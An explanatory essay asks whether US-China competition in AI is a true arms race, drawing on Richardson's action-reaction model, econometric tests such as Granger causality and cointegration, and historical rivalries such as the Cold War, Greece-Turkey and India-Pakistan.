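# Testing whether US-China competition in AI behaves like an arms race

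## What an arms race is, and who says AI is one

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, military officials and company executives often call the competition between them an "AI arms race". This is a claim about cause, because in an arms race each side builds up in response to the other. Two countries can also build the same thing at the same time for their own reasons, such as a technology becoming profitable or firms and ministries at home pressing for money. The two situations can look much the same from the outside, so testing the claim means finding out whether each country is building AI because the other is, or whether both would be building it anyway.

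### What makes a rivalry an arms race

Scholars define arms races in many ways. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, by the economist Ron Smith (2020), gives a short definition that suits the question: "enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers which prompt competitive acquisition of military capability". The rivalry has to last, so a single surge in spending is not enough. The powers have to be hostile, which excludes allies who modernise side by side. They must also be acquiring military capability, and the rivalry has to prompt them to do so. Two countries that would have bought the same weapons without each other are not in an arms race.

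British naval policy before the First World War is a clear case of one side's buildup prompting another's. Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so every ship those navies added raised the number Britain wanted. Lord Grey, the Foreign Secretary when Britain went to war, later wrote that arms on one side must bring arms on the others. The two sides need not buy the same thing. Smith mentions the old contest between castle design and siege equipment. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, described this mutual reaction with a pair of equations, and later researchers have mostly started from those equations when testing for it.

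Some scholars doubt that countries' reactions to each other explain much of their arming. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", and argued that each country arms to meet the demands of its own armaments policy. Nils Petter Gleditsch listed many other explanations, including domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule, leadership of an alliance, long economic upswings and the pull of technology itself. Several of these have obvious counterparts in AI. Chip makers and cloud companies are an interest group, and a jump in what AI systems can do gives every developer a reason to invest, whatever its rivals do.

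Commercial competition can be hard to tell apart from an arms race, because companies also react to each other. Microsoft might build a data centre because Amazon has built one, but both are American firms competing for customers. James Lewis, of the think tank CEPA, bases much of his objection to the arms-race label on this point. He argues that dozens of private firms build AI for profit, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. In an arms race, the rivals are hostile powers seeking military strength. AI can serve both commercial and military purposes, since a bank or an army can use the same chips and models. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), of the Hoover Institution, sees two contests under way at once, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with hardly any control over either.

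Unlike sporting races, arms races have no start or finish line, as Smith notes, following the historian Joseph Maiolo. Many objections to the phrase "AI race" are objections to the idea of a finish line, where one country wins for good. Even if those objections are right, two states could still be arming in response to each other.

Two governments that want only to be safe can still drive each other into an arms race. In what scholars of international relations call a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then responds, and both end up less secure.

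*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. *Capital expenditure* is what companies spend on lasting assets, which in AI are mainly data centres and chips. *Export controls* are government limits on selling goods abroad. In AI they apply chiefly to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the United States uses them to restrict China's supply of compute. What they cover changes with policy. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 was then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former Pentagon official.

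### The case that the race is real

American officials from both parties have argued that the country is in a race and must win it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work.

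The following year, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, the president calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration's reason, given on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

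Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, applied the idea to the armed forces in a January memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered a system for putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also told his staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), from Brookings, played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, used the same phrase in a passage that the NonZero Newsletter quotes. He says AI has become the decisive tool of attack and defence in cyberspace,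 and he wants tighter limits on chip exports.

Some researchers also think the race is real. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States, China and other states are investing in AI because it can greatly increase a state's power. Mohammad Eslami, Alena Vieira and colleagues, in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, treat such races as already happening and examine how armed forces bring AI into their command systems and doctrines.

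Most of these speakers talk about how much the winner stands to gain or the danger of coming second. Few claim that China's build-up causes America's, or the reverse. Hegseth instead says that the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector drives the race. A government could accept all of these arguments and still be building mainly for domestic reasons.

### The case that it is something else

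Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in detail against the arms race label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Countries may well be racing to adopt it across their industries, and they do compete to use it militarily, but Scharre finds that the military competition does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He uses a test from the scholar Michael Wallace, in which the decisive sign is abnormally fast growth in defence spending. Under that test, a state can modernise its forces, even with a particular rival in mind, without being in an arms race.

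Scharre still thinks the competition could do harm, because armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he again disputed the idea of an arms race in spending, but he feared an "arms race in speed", in which each military hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines decide faster. That would be a very clear case of action and reaction, though it might barely show in a defence budget.

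In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a lead brings only a temporary advantage, unless the leader uses it to conquer or permanently disable the other side. They also argue that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers, because developers publish papers, lose researchers to competitors and offer services that others can copy. The best argument for a lasting lead, which they consider, is that an AI system able to improve itself might compound its advantage quickly. They reply that returns will probably diminish and that hardware and electricity will limit progress, which would give a rival time to catch up. That reply depends on a forecast, so it will not convince readers who expect faster returns.

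The point about leaks fits poorly with the essay's title. If faster American work speeds up Chinese work, then one side's progress causes the other's, though through imitation rather than fear. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that fear could follow, since treating AI as a race may itself set off a security dilemma. They most firmly reject the idea that AI is a contest somebody wins.

Kahl objects to treating AI competition as a single contest. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, he describes separate competitions over the most advanced models, over computing infrastructure, over whose technology and standards the rest of the world uses, and over AI in physical systems such as factories, vehicles and military platforms. A lead in one does not automatically produce a lead in another. He expects the United States and China to end up ahead in different areas, an outcome he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity.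 He and Jim Mitre had already identified at least five distinct races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. Kahl's view therefore allows for an arms race in one part of the field and ordinary competition in the others.

### An innovation race with security motives

Other scholars find neither label satisfactory. Carlo Diehl and Daniel Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, concluded that states are plainly competing over AI, but not in a classic arms race. With Stefka Schmid and another colleague, they later proposed a middle term, the "geopolitical innovation race", in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025). That study of policy documents describes governments that see innovation as contributing to national security, mix economic and security interests with a wish for status, and seldom take opportunities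 to cooperate. Jakob Landwehr-Matlé, Kai Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, also name status, a motive distinct from profit and fear, as a possible driver.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society, suspects that the United States and China are in different contests. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts an arms race, which relies on secrecy and denial, with an innovation race, which has many rounds and many winners, and a platform race, in which the widest adoption counts. Graylin argues that the United States is investing in an arms race and a dash for AGI, while China competes more and more on innovation and adoption. If he is right, one country might react strongly to the other but get only a weak reaction in return, which tends to be overlooked when the competition is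 called an "arms race".

### Why the answer matters

People use the claim that AI is a race to argue against regulating it or slowing it down. Vice President JD Vance has warned, in words that Arbel and Tokson quote, that an American pause for safety could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Industry lobbyists invoked the race to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In an essay against safety regulation, cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI altogether. Graylin reports that the usual refrain from Silicon Valley is "if we slow down, China won't". That is a prediction about how China would respond, and it fits badly with the idea of an arms race. In an arms race, China would build partly because the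 United States does, so American restraint would remove one of its reasons to build. The refrain may well be correct if China would build at the same pace regardless, but then China would not be reacting to the United States as an arms race requires.

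## Deciding in advance what would count as an arms race

Before looking at the spending figures, researchers testing the claim that the United States and China are in an arms race should settle on forecasts that events could prove wrong. Otherwise almost any pattern can seem to support the claim. Smith, in his chapter of *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2020), edited by Gleditsch, warns that it is unclear what evidence would falsify Richardson's arms race model. Researchers can keep changing measures, periods and control variables until the results match what they already believed.

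The label can also cover many kinds of competition. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, divides arms races into latent races over resources such as chips and talent, conventional races over usable military capabilities, and existential races, which governments present as a matter of survival. It concludes that US-China competition in AI fits all three categories, but mainly the latent one. The latent category is useful because much of the competition is over chips and data centres. But two countries can compete for chips and talent for purely commercial reasons, so putting their competition in this category doesn't show whether either country is responding to the other.

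### Six explanations for the same growth

Suppose AI spending rises quickly in both countries for several years. Of the six explanations considered here, only *mutual reaction*, in which each country builds more because the other does, makes the competition an arms race.

*Reaction by one side only* is also possible, and two passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggest that the United States might be the side reacting. In one, journalists report that President Biden's senior officials privately said every move was calculated to keep China from getting ahead in AI. In the other, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and differ in important ways from how China describes AI. Both passages concern what people say, so they are weak evidence about what either country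 would have spent without the other.

A *common cause* can raise AI spending in both countries at once. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed companies everywhere that chatbots had a large market. Researchers had also found that models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more compute and data, which gave every developer a reason to buy chips. When chip makers can deliver more, buyers in both countries can spend more. In their study of two centuries of rivalry between Greece and its Turkish neighbour, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou similarly point out that general changes in military technology can raise several states' military spending at the same time.

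*Rivalry among firms inside one country* could produce the growth without any foreign competitor. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees the race to AGI this way, as a contest mainly among American companies. *Momentum from domestic interests* could produce it without any competitor at all, if companies and officials at home gain from the spending. Smith notes that a military-industrial complex can make arms spending grow exponentially with no reaction to a rival.

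Finally, in *diffusion*, the follower copies the leader. The leader's discoveries make the follower's progress quicker and cheaper, whether or not the follower feels threatened.

Several of these causes may contribute at once. The competition counts as an arms race only if mutual reaction explains a substantial part of the growth on both sides and the pursuit of military strength is part of the reason for it.

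### What to look for

The table sets out what should happen if each explanation is right.

| Explanation | Timing | Who reacts to whom | Stated reasons | After one side slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual reaction | Each country's increases follow visible or expected moves by the other | Each country to the other | Plans and budgets in both countries cite the rival's build-up | The other slows too, after a delay |
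| Reaction by one side only | One country's increases keep following the other's | One country to the other, with no effect in return | Only the reacting country's plans cite the rival | The reacting country slows if its rival does; the rival carries on if the reacting country slows |
| Common cause | Both rise soon after the same event, and so do countries outside the rivalry | Neither to the other | Customer demand, technical results, better chip supply | The other carries on, unless the shared cause has faded |
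| Rivalry among firms inside one country | Firms' increases follow those of domestic competitors | Firms to other firms at home | Market share, customers, recruitment | Firms in the other country carry on |
| Momentum from domestic interests | Increases follow budget cycles, elections and lobbying | Governments and firms to pressure at home | Jobs, regional growth, existing programmes | The other carries on |
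| Diffusion | The follower's models improve soon after the leader's breakthroughs | The follower to the leader's discoveries | The follower's engineers cite or use the leader's methods | The follower's progress slows once it runs out of things to copy; the leader carries on if the follower slows |

While both countries are growing, timing is a poor guide to which is responding to the other. Data centres take years to plan, and governments respond to what they expect a rival to build as well as to what it has built. A country that expects its rival to expand may therefore move first and look like the one that started the race. Its forecast may also be badly wrong, as Albert Wohlstetter found for American forecasts of Soviet missiles. Stated reasons can mislead too, because a company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation can gain from mentioning China whatever its real motive. Different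 causes can produce the same figures, which statisticians call the identification problem.

A slowdown is more informative, because the explanations then lead to different forecasts. Suppose an electricity shortage cut American investment. Chinese investment should eventually fall too if the two countries are reacting to each other, but it should continue if the cause was ChatGPT, competition among Chinese firms or pressure from Chinese ministries.

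For a slowdown to show whether one country reacts to the other, its cause must affect only one of them. A worldwide loss of confidence in AI would cut investment in both, and the result would look like mutual reaction. The rival must also notice the slowdown and have time to change its plans. An American slowdown can only show whether China reacts to the United States, so testing the reverse requires a Chinese slowdown.

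Diffusion and mutual reaction are harder to separate in this way, since China might progress more slowly after a US slowdown under either one. Looking at spending separately from technical progress helps. If China had been arming against the United States, it could spend less after the slowdown, but if it had been copying American discoveries, it might have to spend more to make the next ones itself.

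### How a leader can speed up its rival

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader speeds up its followers, and they cite recent cases. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it openly in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also release models for others to build on, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, based some smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to speed up followers further.

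Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would make models more capable. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, so competitors could put money and staff into it with much less risk of failure. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

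The sequence fits diffusion well, but also fits parallel work. Because the idea was already in circulation, DeepSeek might have produced something like R1 at about the same time without o1. Records of what its researchers were working on before September 2024 and what they changed afterwards would be better evidence than the four-month gap. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared, so copying can go in both directions, and a country can lead in one technique while following in another.

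Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two strong counterexamples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Their advantage depends on industrial capacity, huge investment and know-how that engineers learn on the job and cannot easily write down, whereas AI methods leak far more easily.

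*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, supports the counterexamples. Gilli and Gilli write that international relations scholars have generally assumed rising states can close a military gap fairly easily by using the leader's research. They argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is now harder, even though globalisation and better communications help imitators. One of their two cases is China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters. A more recent US Air Force analysis, described in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), attributes part of China's difficulty to a mistaken belief that advanced technology explains America's success. The analysis holds that the key was combining stealth with the rest of air warfare.

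Stealth also shows that a country can react strongly to a rival without catching up. Military Times reports that China has invested heavily in stealth aircraft and in air defences designed to detect them. Those defences are useful only against an opponent with stealth aircraft, so they are much better evidence of a reaction than a new Chinese fighter would be. Most AI spending is harder to interpret, because a data centre is useful whatever the other country builds.

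AI probably combines the two patterns. Algorithms spread quickly, but the machines that make advanced chips do not. If diffusion is important, Chinese models should follow American advances in technique after a short delay, even where China remains well behind in compute. An American government that feared this could try to close the channels through which techniques spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, finds that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

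### Why fast growth is not enough

Political scientists who study whether arms races lead to war need a rule for picking arms races out of two centuries of military data. Many of these rules are based on military growth. Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, required a country's military spending to grow faster on average in the years before a dispute than over the whole period from 1816 to 1980. Growth also had to be faster in the second half of the pre-dispute years than in the first, which excluded steady growth. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, compared Horn's measure with one by Paul Diehl and found that, by either measure, disputes were more likely to escalate to war after a build-up.

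Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, looked for "interdependent arming" among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. Steven Miller sets out a version of their rule in the codebook for *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, a teaching dataset. Two states must be rivals, and both must increase their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years. Historical evidence must also indicate that each built up because of the other, rather than by coincidence or for other reasons.

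The growth part of this rule suits defence budgets, which are large and usually change slowly. Three years of 8% growth comes to about 26%, which is a big increase for an army, but a young industry can grow by that much in a few months. If a new technology became profitable and companies in two countries each doubled their investment every year, both would pass the 8% mark even if neither was reacting to the other. They could also pass Horn's test for acceleration, because spending on a successful technology often speeds up in its early years.

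Greece and Turkey provide a real case of this kind. Between 1930 and 1956 they were at peace and had no militarised disputes, yet Nioutsikos and colleagues still found periods in which both built up their forces. They attribute these to the wider European crisis before the Second World War and to the early Cold War. Growth rules can also miss a race. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans set out to acquire two dreadnought battleships, and Greece ordered its own in reply. Greek leaders considered attacking before the Ottoman ships arrived. Yet some earlier researchers had found no mutual build-up at any point in the two countries' history.

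Nioutsikos and colleagues use spending figures only to find periods worth investigating, and leave historians to establish the motives. They also compare each year's spending growth with what was normal for that stage of the rivalry, instead of using one threshold for every period. A sensible equivalent for AI would be to compare the growth of AI investment in the US and China with its growth in countries outside the rivalry. If investment rises just as fast in those countries, the rivalry is unlikely to explain much of the American and Chinese increase.

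### When a large lead discourages the rival

Richardson assumed that a country acquires more arms in response to a rival's. But a country can also acquire fewer, when its rival is so far ahead that there seems little point in trying to match it. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

A simple model of a contest shows how it works. Suppose the leader spends *x*, the follower spends *y*, and the follower's chance of winning is *y*/(*x* + *y*). If the prize is worth *V* to the follower, its best choice is to spend

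*y* = √(*Vx*) − *x*.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. The follower does best to spend 16 if the leader spends 4, 25 if the leader spends 25, 16 if the leader spends 64, and nothing if the leader spends 100. The follower's best spending therefore rises with the leader's at first, then falls. A straight line fitted through the first three cases is almost flat, so a researcher who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the follower hardly reacts to the leader.

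In the same model, a leader whose rival is far behind spends more as the rival draws closer. The United States could therefore react positively to China while China reacts negatively to the United States. A test that allows only positive reactions would miss this asymmetry. The asymmetry would also change what to expect from an American slowdown, since a discouraged China might speed up once it thought it could catch up.

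A discouraged rival may also put its effort elsewhere. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whose work Smith describes in Gleditsch's volume, argue that when each investment returns more than the last, the dominant side extends its lead in its chosen technology and weaker opponents have reason to choose a different one. Graylin argues that China competes more on applying AI than on building the largest models. If so, discouragement is one possible reason.

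American export controls make discouragement hard to detect, because a country that cannot buy the best chips may spend less on them no matter how much it wants to compete. Chinese developers' response to the controls is more revealing than the amount they spent. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, and developers responded by using chips that complied with the rules, designing models that needed less compute and improving their software. They seem to have been working around the controls rather than giving up.

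## The Richardson model and its record as a test

Richardson began putting the causes of war into equations during the First World War, while he was serving in an ambulance unit. His main book on arms races, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out only in 1960, seven years after his death. The model has one equation for each country. In the notation that Smith uses, they are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

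d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the quantities of arms that countries A and B hold, *t* is time, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which those quantities change. A builds faster when B has more arms, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. A builds more slowly when it already has a lot of arms, because they are a burden on the country, and *a* measures this effect, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant *g*, which he called grievance, is A's push to arm regardless of how many arms B has. In B's equation, *l* is the reaction to A's arms, *b* is the fatigue and *h* is the grievance.

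The reaction coefficients are *k* and *l*. To say that two countries are in an arms race is to say that both coefficients are above zero and large enough to matter. The terms *g* and *h* cover every other reason for building, including profit, domestic politics and threats from third countries. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Where the build-up levels off

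Arms stop growing when both speeds are zero, which happens when

*ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*.

The equation for B gives *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Putting that into A's equation and collecting the terms in *x* gives A's resting level, and the same steps give B's:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

*y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

If *g* and *h* are positive, these levels are positive only when *ab* is larger than *kl*, which is also the condition for the race to be stable. If A adds one unit of arms, B eventually adds *l*/*b* units in reply, and A answers each of those with *k*/*a* units of its own. One full round of reactions thus turns one unit into *kl*/*ab* units. If *ab* is larger than *kl*, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up dies away, but if *kl* is larger, the rounds grow and the build-up never stops.

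If *a* and *b* are both 1, *k* and *l* are both 0.5, and *g* and *h* are both 10, each country wants an arms level of 10 plus half its rival's level, and both settle at 20. If neither reacted to the other, both would settle at 10, so mutual reaction accounts for half of what they hold. The table shows what happens when only the reaction coefficients change.

| A's reaction (*k*) | B's reaction (*l*) | *kl* | A settles at | B settles at |
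|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | no limit | no limit |

If *k* stays at 0.5 and *l* rises to 2.5, only B has become much more reactive, but the race still runs away. A stronger reaction from one side is enough, provided the other side reacts at least a little. If A ignores B completely, B arms heavily and then stops. A stable race can also be very expensive. With *l* at 1.5, A holds six times and B ten times what they would have held without reacting.

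The same equations give the speed of the runaway race. After a long time, the constants *g* and *h* are tiny compared with the arms, and both countries' arms grow at the same rate *r*, which satisfies (*r* + *a*)(*r* + *b*) = *kl*. Here (*r* + 1)² = 1.25, so *r* is about 0.12, or 12% a period. The ratio of B's arms to A's settles at about 2.24.

Adding a third country can make a stable system unstable. Suppose three countries each have a fatigue coefficient of 1 and react to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6. Any two of them alone would be stable, because the product of their reaction coefficients, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients, 1. All three together are unstable, because each now reacts to two rivals, and their arms grow by about 20% a period. A researcher who modelled only one pair would wrongly conclude that the build-up would level off.

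### From equations to yearly figures

Governments usually set budgets once a year, so researchers replace the continuous speed of growth with the change from one year to the next. A simple version of A's equation is

*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ = *g* + *ky*ₜ₋₁ − *ax*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is A's spending this year, *x*ₜ₋₁ and *y*ₜ₋₁ are last year's spending by A and B, and *e*ₜ stands for everything else that affected A's budget this year. A regression finds the values of *g*, *k* and *a* that leave the smallest errors overall. The researcher then checks whether *k* is positive, and whether it is too large to put down to chance. B's equation gets the same treatment.

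The researcher has to decide how long a reaction takes. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, use the rival's spending in the same year, which allows for quick responses. But if A and B both react within the year, each figure helps to determine the other, and the estimate of A's reaction to B can pick up B's reaction to A. Including several past years allows for slower responses but needs more data, which is a severe constraint in short races. Rattinger (1976) shows in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that with six yearly observations and four explanatory variables, the equation has to explain more than 99% of the variation to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

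The choice of units matters too. Many researchers use logarithms of spending, so a coefficient of 0.4 means that a 10% rise in B's spending goes with a rise of about 4% in A's. Others use military spending as a share of GDP. This shows how heavy the burden is but can hide a build-up in a fast-growing economy, because the share stays the same if a country doubles both its GDP and its military spending. Counting warheads or ships avoids exchange-rate problems but leaves out quality. Many studies also control for national income, because a richer country can afford more arms whatever its rival does.

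Even a well-measured coefficient can have more than one interpretation. Richardson took *a* to be fatigue. But the same equation results if A has a target for its arms and closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year, because factories and budget committees move slowly. In that case, *a* is the speed at which A approaches its target. A small *a* might therefore mean that arms are a light burden or that A adjusts slowly. On either interpretation, A's eventual response to one more unit of B's arms is *k*/*a*, which is often more useful to know than *k* alone.

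### Series that rise together

Suppose A's spending over five years is 100, 110, 121, 133 and 146, and B's is 50, 60, 72, 86 and 104. The correlation between them is above 0.99, although A is simply growing by 10% a year and B by 20%. Almost any two series that trend upwards will correlate like this, and statisticians call it spurious correlation. More data may not help because, as Dunne and colleagues explain, when two series drift and have no lasting relationship, the estimated coefficient does not converge on a true value as more years are added.

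One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), writing about South Asia, judged that rates of change seem to give the best evidence of action and reaction. A researcher would look for years when B's growth was unusually fast and check whether A's growth then increased. The example has no such years, so the apparent connection disappears.

Researchers also test for *Granger causality*. Suppose a forecast of A's budget based only on A's past budgets is typically off by 5, and adding B's past budgets reduces that error to 3. If chance alone would rarely produce so large an improvement, B's spending Granger-causes A's.

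Granger causality tests whether one variable helps to predict another, which is not enough to show that it causes the other. Dunne and Smith (2010), in *Military Expenditure and Granger Causality*, point out that weather forecasts Granger-cause the weather. Similarly, people who expect a higher income may start spending before it arrives, so their spending helps to predict their income, although the expected income caused the spending. If a country arms because it expects its rival to arm, the test can wrongly suggest that the country caused its rival's buildup.

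The results also depend heavily on details of the set-up. Dunne and Smith tested whether American GDP helped to predict American military spending between 1950 and 2009. When they used two past years and no time trend, the evidence that it did looked very strong. If GDP had no predictive value, a result that strong would turn up in about 2 of every 10,000 samples. When they used one past year and a time trend, the result was weak enough that one at least as strong would turn up about half the time even if GDP had no predictive value.

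Two series that each drift over time are *cointegrated* if they tend to return to a stable relationship with each other. Suppose India usually spends 2.5 times as much on its military as Pakistan does, so that it spends 10 when Pakistan spends 4. If India's spending then rises to 12 and the series are cointegrated, the ratio will tend to return to 2.5 over the following years, because India's spending falls, Pakistan's rises towards 4.8, or both move part of the way. If the series are only spuriously correlated, the ratio has no such tendency.

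Cointegration between two countries' military spending implies Granger causality in at least one direction, but it does not show that either country fears the other. Two oil exporters whose military budgets both follow the oil price could have cointegrated spending without being rivals. The estimated relationship may also be implausible. In American data, Dunne and Smith found a cointegrating relationship in which a 1% rise in military spending lowered GDP by almost half a percent in the long run, and they did not think this should be taken at face value.

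### Exponential growth and the identification problem

Richardson tested his model on military spending from 1908 to 1914 by the Entente and the Central Powers, the two alliances that fought the First World War. Spending grew exponentially, and he took this as support for the model, because an unstable race in the model produces exponential growth.

Many other processes also produce it. Suppose that late in the runaway race described earlier, A holds 10,000 units of arms and B holds 22,400. A's equation gives a next increase of 0.5 × 22,400 − 10,000, or 1,200, ignoring the constant, which is now negligible. Now suppose instead that each country ignores the other but has an arms industry powerful enough to win a 12% increase in arms every year. A's next increase is again 1,200, and the two accounts continue to match in later years. More figures from the same period could not show which account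 was right, which is the identification problem in its simplest form. Both countries might also be reacting to a third, with the same result.

Like the slowdowns discussed earlier, a change that affects only one country can distinguish between the accounts. In the stable example where both countries settle at 20, suppose that A's grievance *g* falls from 10 to 4 after a change of government. A's arms fall to 12 and B's fall to 16, even though only A has changed. If B had not been reacting to A, its arms would have stayed at 20. Dunne and Smith, writing about military spending and the economy, warn that such changes can be hard to find. Richardson's seven years of rising budgets contain no obvious example.

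Richardson also thought that runaway growth could lead to war, though he noted that other conflicts had not been preceded by an arms race. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that, on average, the risk of conflict did not rise in the two or three years after a country increased its military spending. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a risk of conflict about 2% lower ten years later. But most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars, and many of the build-ups had nothing to do with a rival, so the result doesn't show what happens when two hostile powers arm against each other.

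### The United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War seems the obvious place to find mutual reaction. The main competing explanation was bureaucratic momentum, in which officials start from last year's budget and add to it, whatever the other superpower does. Last year's spending usually predicts this year's very well, so the regression supports mutual reaction only if including the rival's spending improves the prediction.

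Statistical tests had found little hard evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other, according to a 1988 research project summary listed by Grantome. Yet American officials regularly justified higher defence budgets by pointing to Soviet increases. *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (Ostrom and Marra, 1986) tried to resolve this contradiction by modelling the defence budget as the product of several steps and using a new estimate of Soviet spending. The choice of estimate matters because American officials could react only to what they believed the Soviet Union was spending, so a study that uses the wrong series can miss a real reaction.

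A reaction can also be hard to detect when each country forecasts the other's spending well. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, analysed both countries' military spending together with American national income and the level of diplomatic hostility. They found patterns consistent with two states that formed sensible expectations of each other and adjusted in advance. If each side foresees the other's increase and budgets for it, the rival's spending last year helps little in predicting this year's budget, even though the rivalry is driving both budgets. After a shock, both countries' spending rose and fell in cycles, but the American cycle was shorter, so the two were often out of step. A simple test with one fixed delay is then even less likely to find the connection.

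Momentum does not explain everything either. Dunne and Smith report that American military spending reached almost 15% of GDP in 1953, during the Korean War, and 10% in 1967, during the Vietnam War. It had fallen to 5.7% by 1979, then rose to 7.8% in 1986 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's election and worsening relations with Moscow. A bureaucracy adding a little each year would not produce these swings. They look more like responses to wars and Soviet conduct than to the size of the Soviet budget, and such responses would be hard to detect with a regression that includes only the two budgets.

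### Greece and Turkey, India and Pakistan

Neighbours with a long history of hostility might give clearer results than two superpowers with interests all over the world. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, reanalysed the data on that rivalry with newer statistical methods. They found a form of cointegration between the two countries' military spending, but not the form Richardson's model implies. The budgets were related, but the study could not show that each country was building up in response to the other. Both belong to NATO, for example, and pressures on the alliance could affect both budgets.

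India and Pakistan have provided the best statistical case for a Richardson race. *Arms Race, Military Expenditure and Economic Growth in India* (Hou, 2009) reviews the studies. One by Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith covered 1962 to 1996 and found a stable long-run relationship in which India spent about twice as much as Pakistan, with Granger causality in both directions. Dunne and Smith later used revised data for the same years and still found a long-run relationship, but with a ratio of about 2.5.

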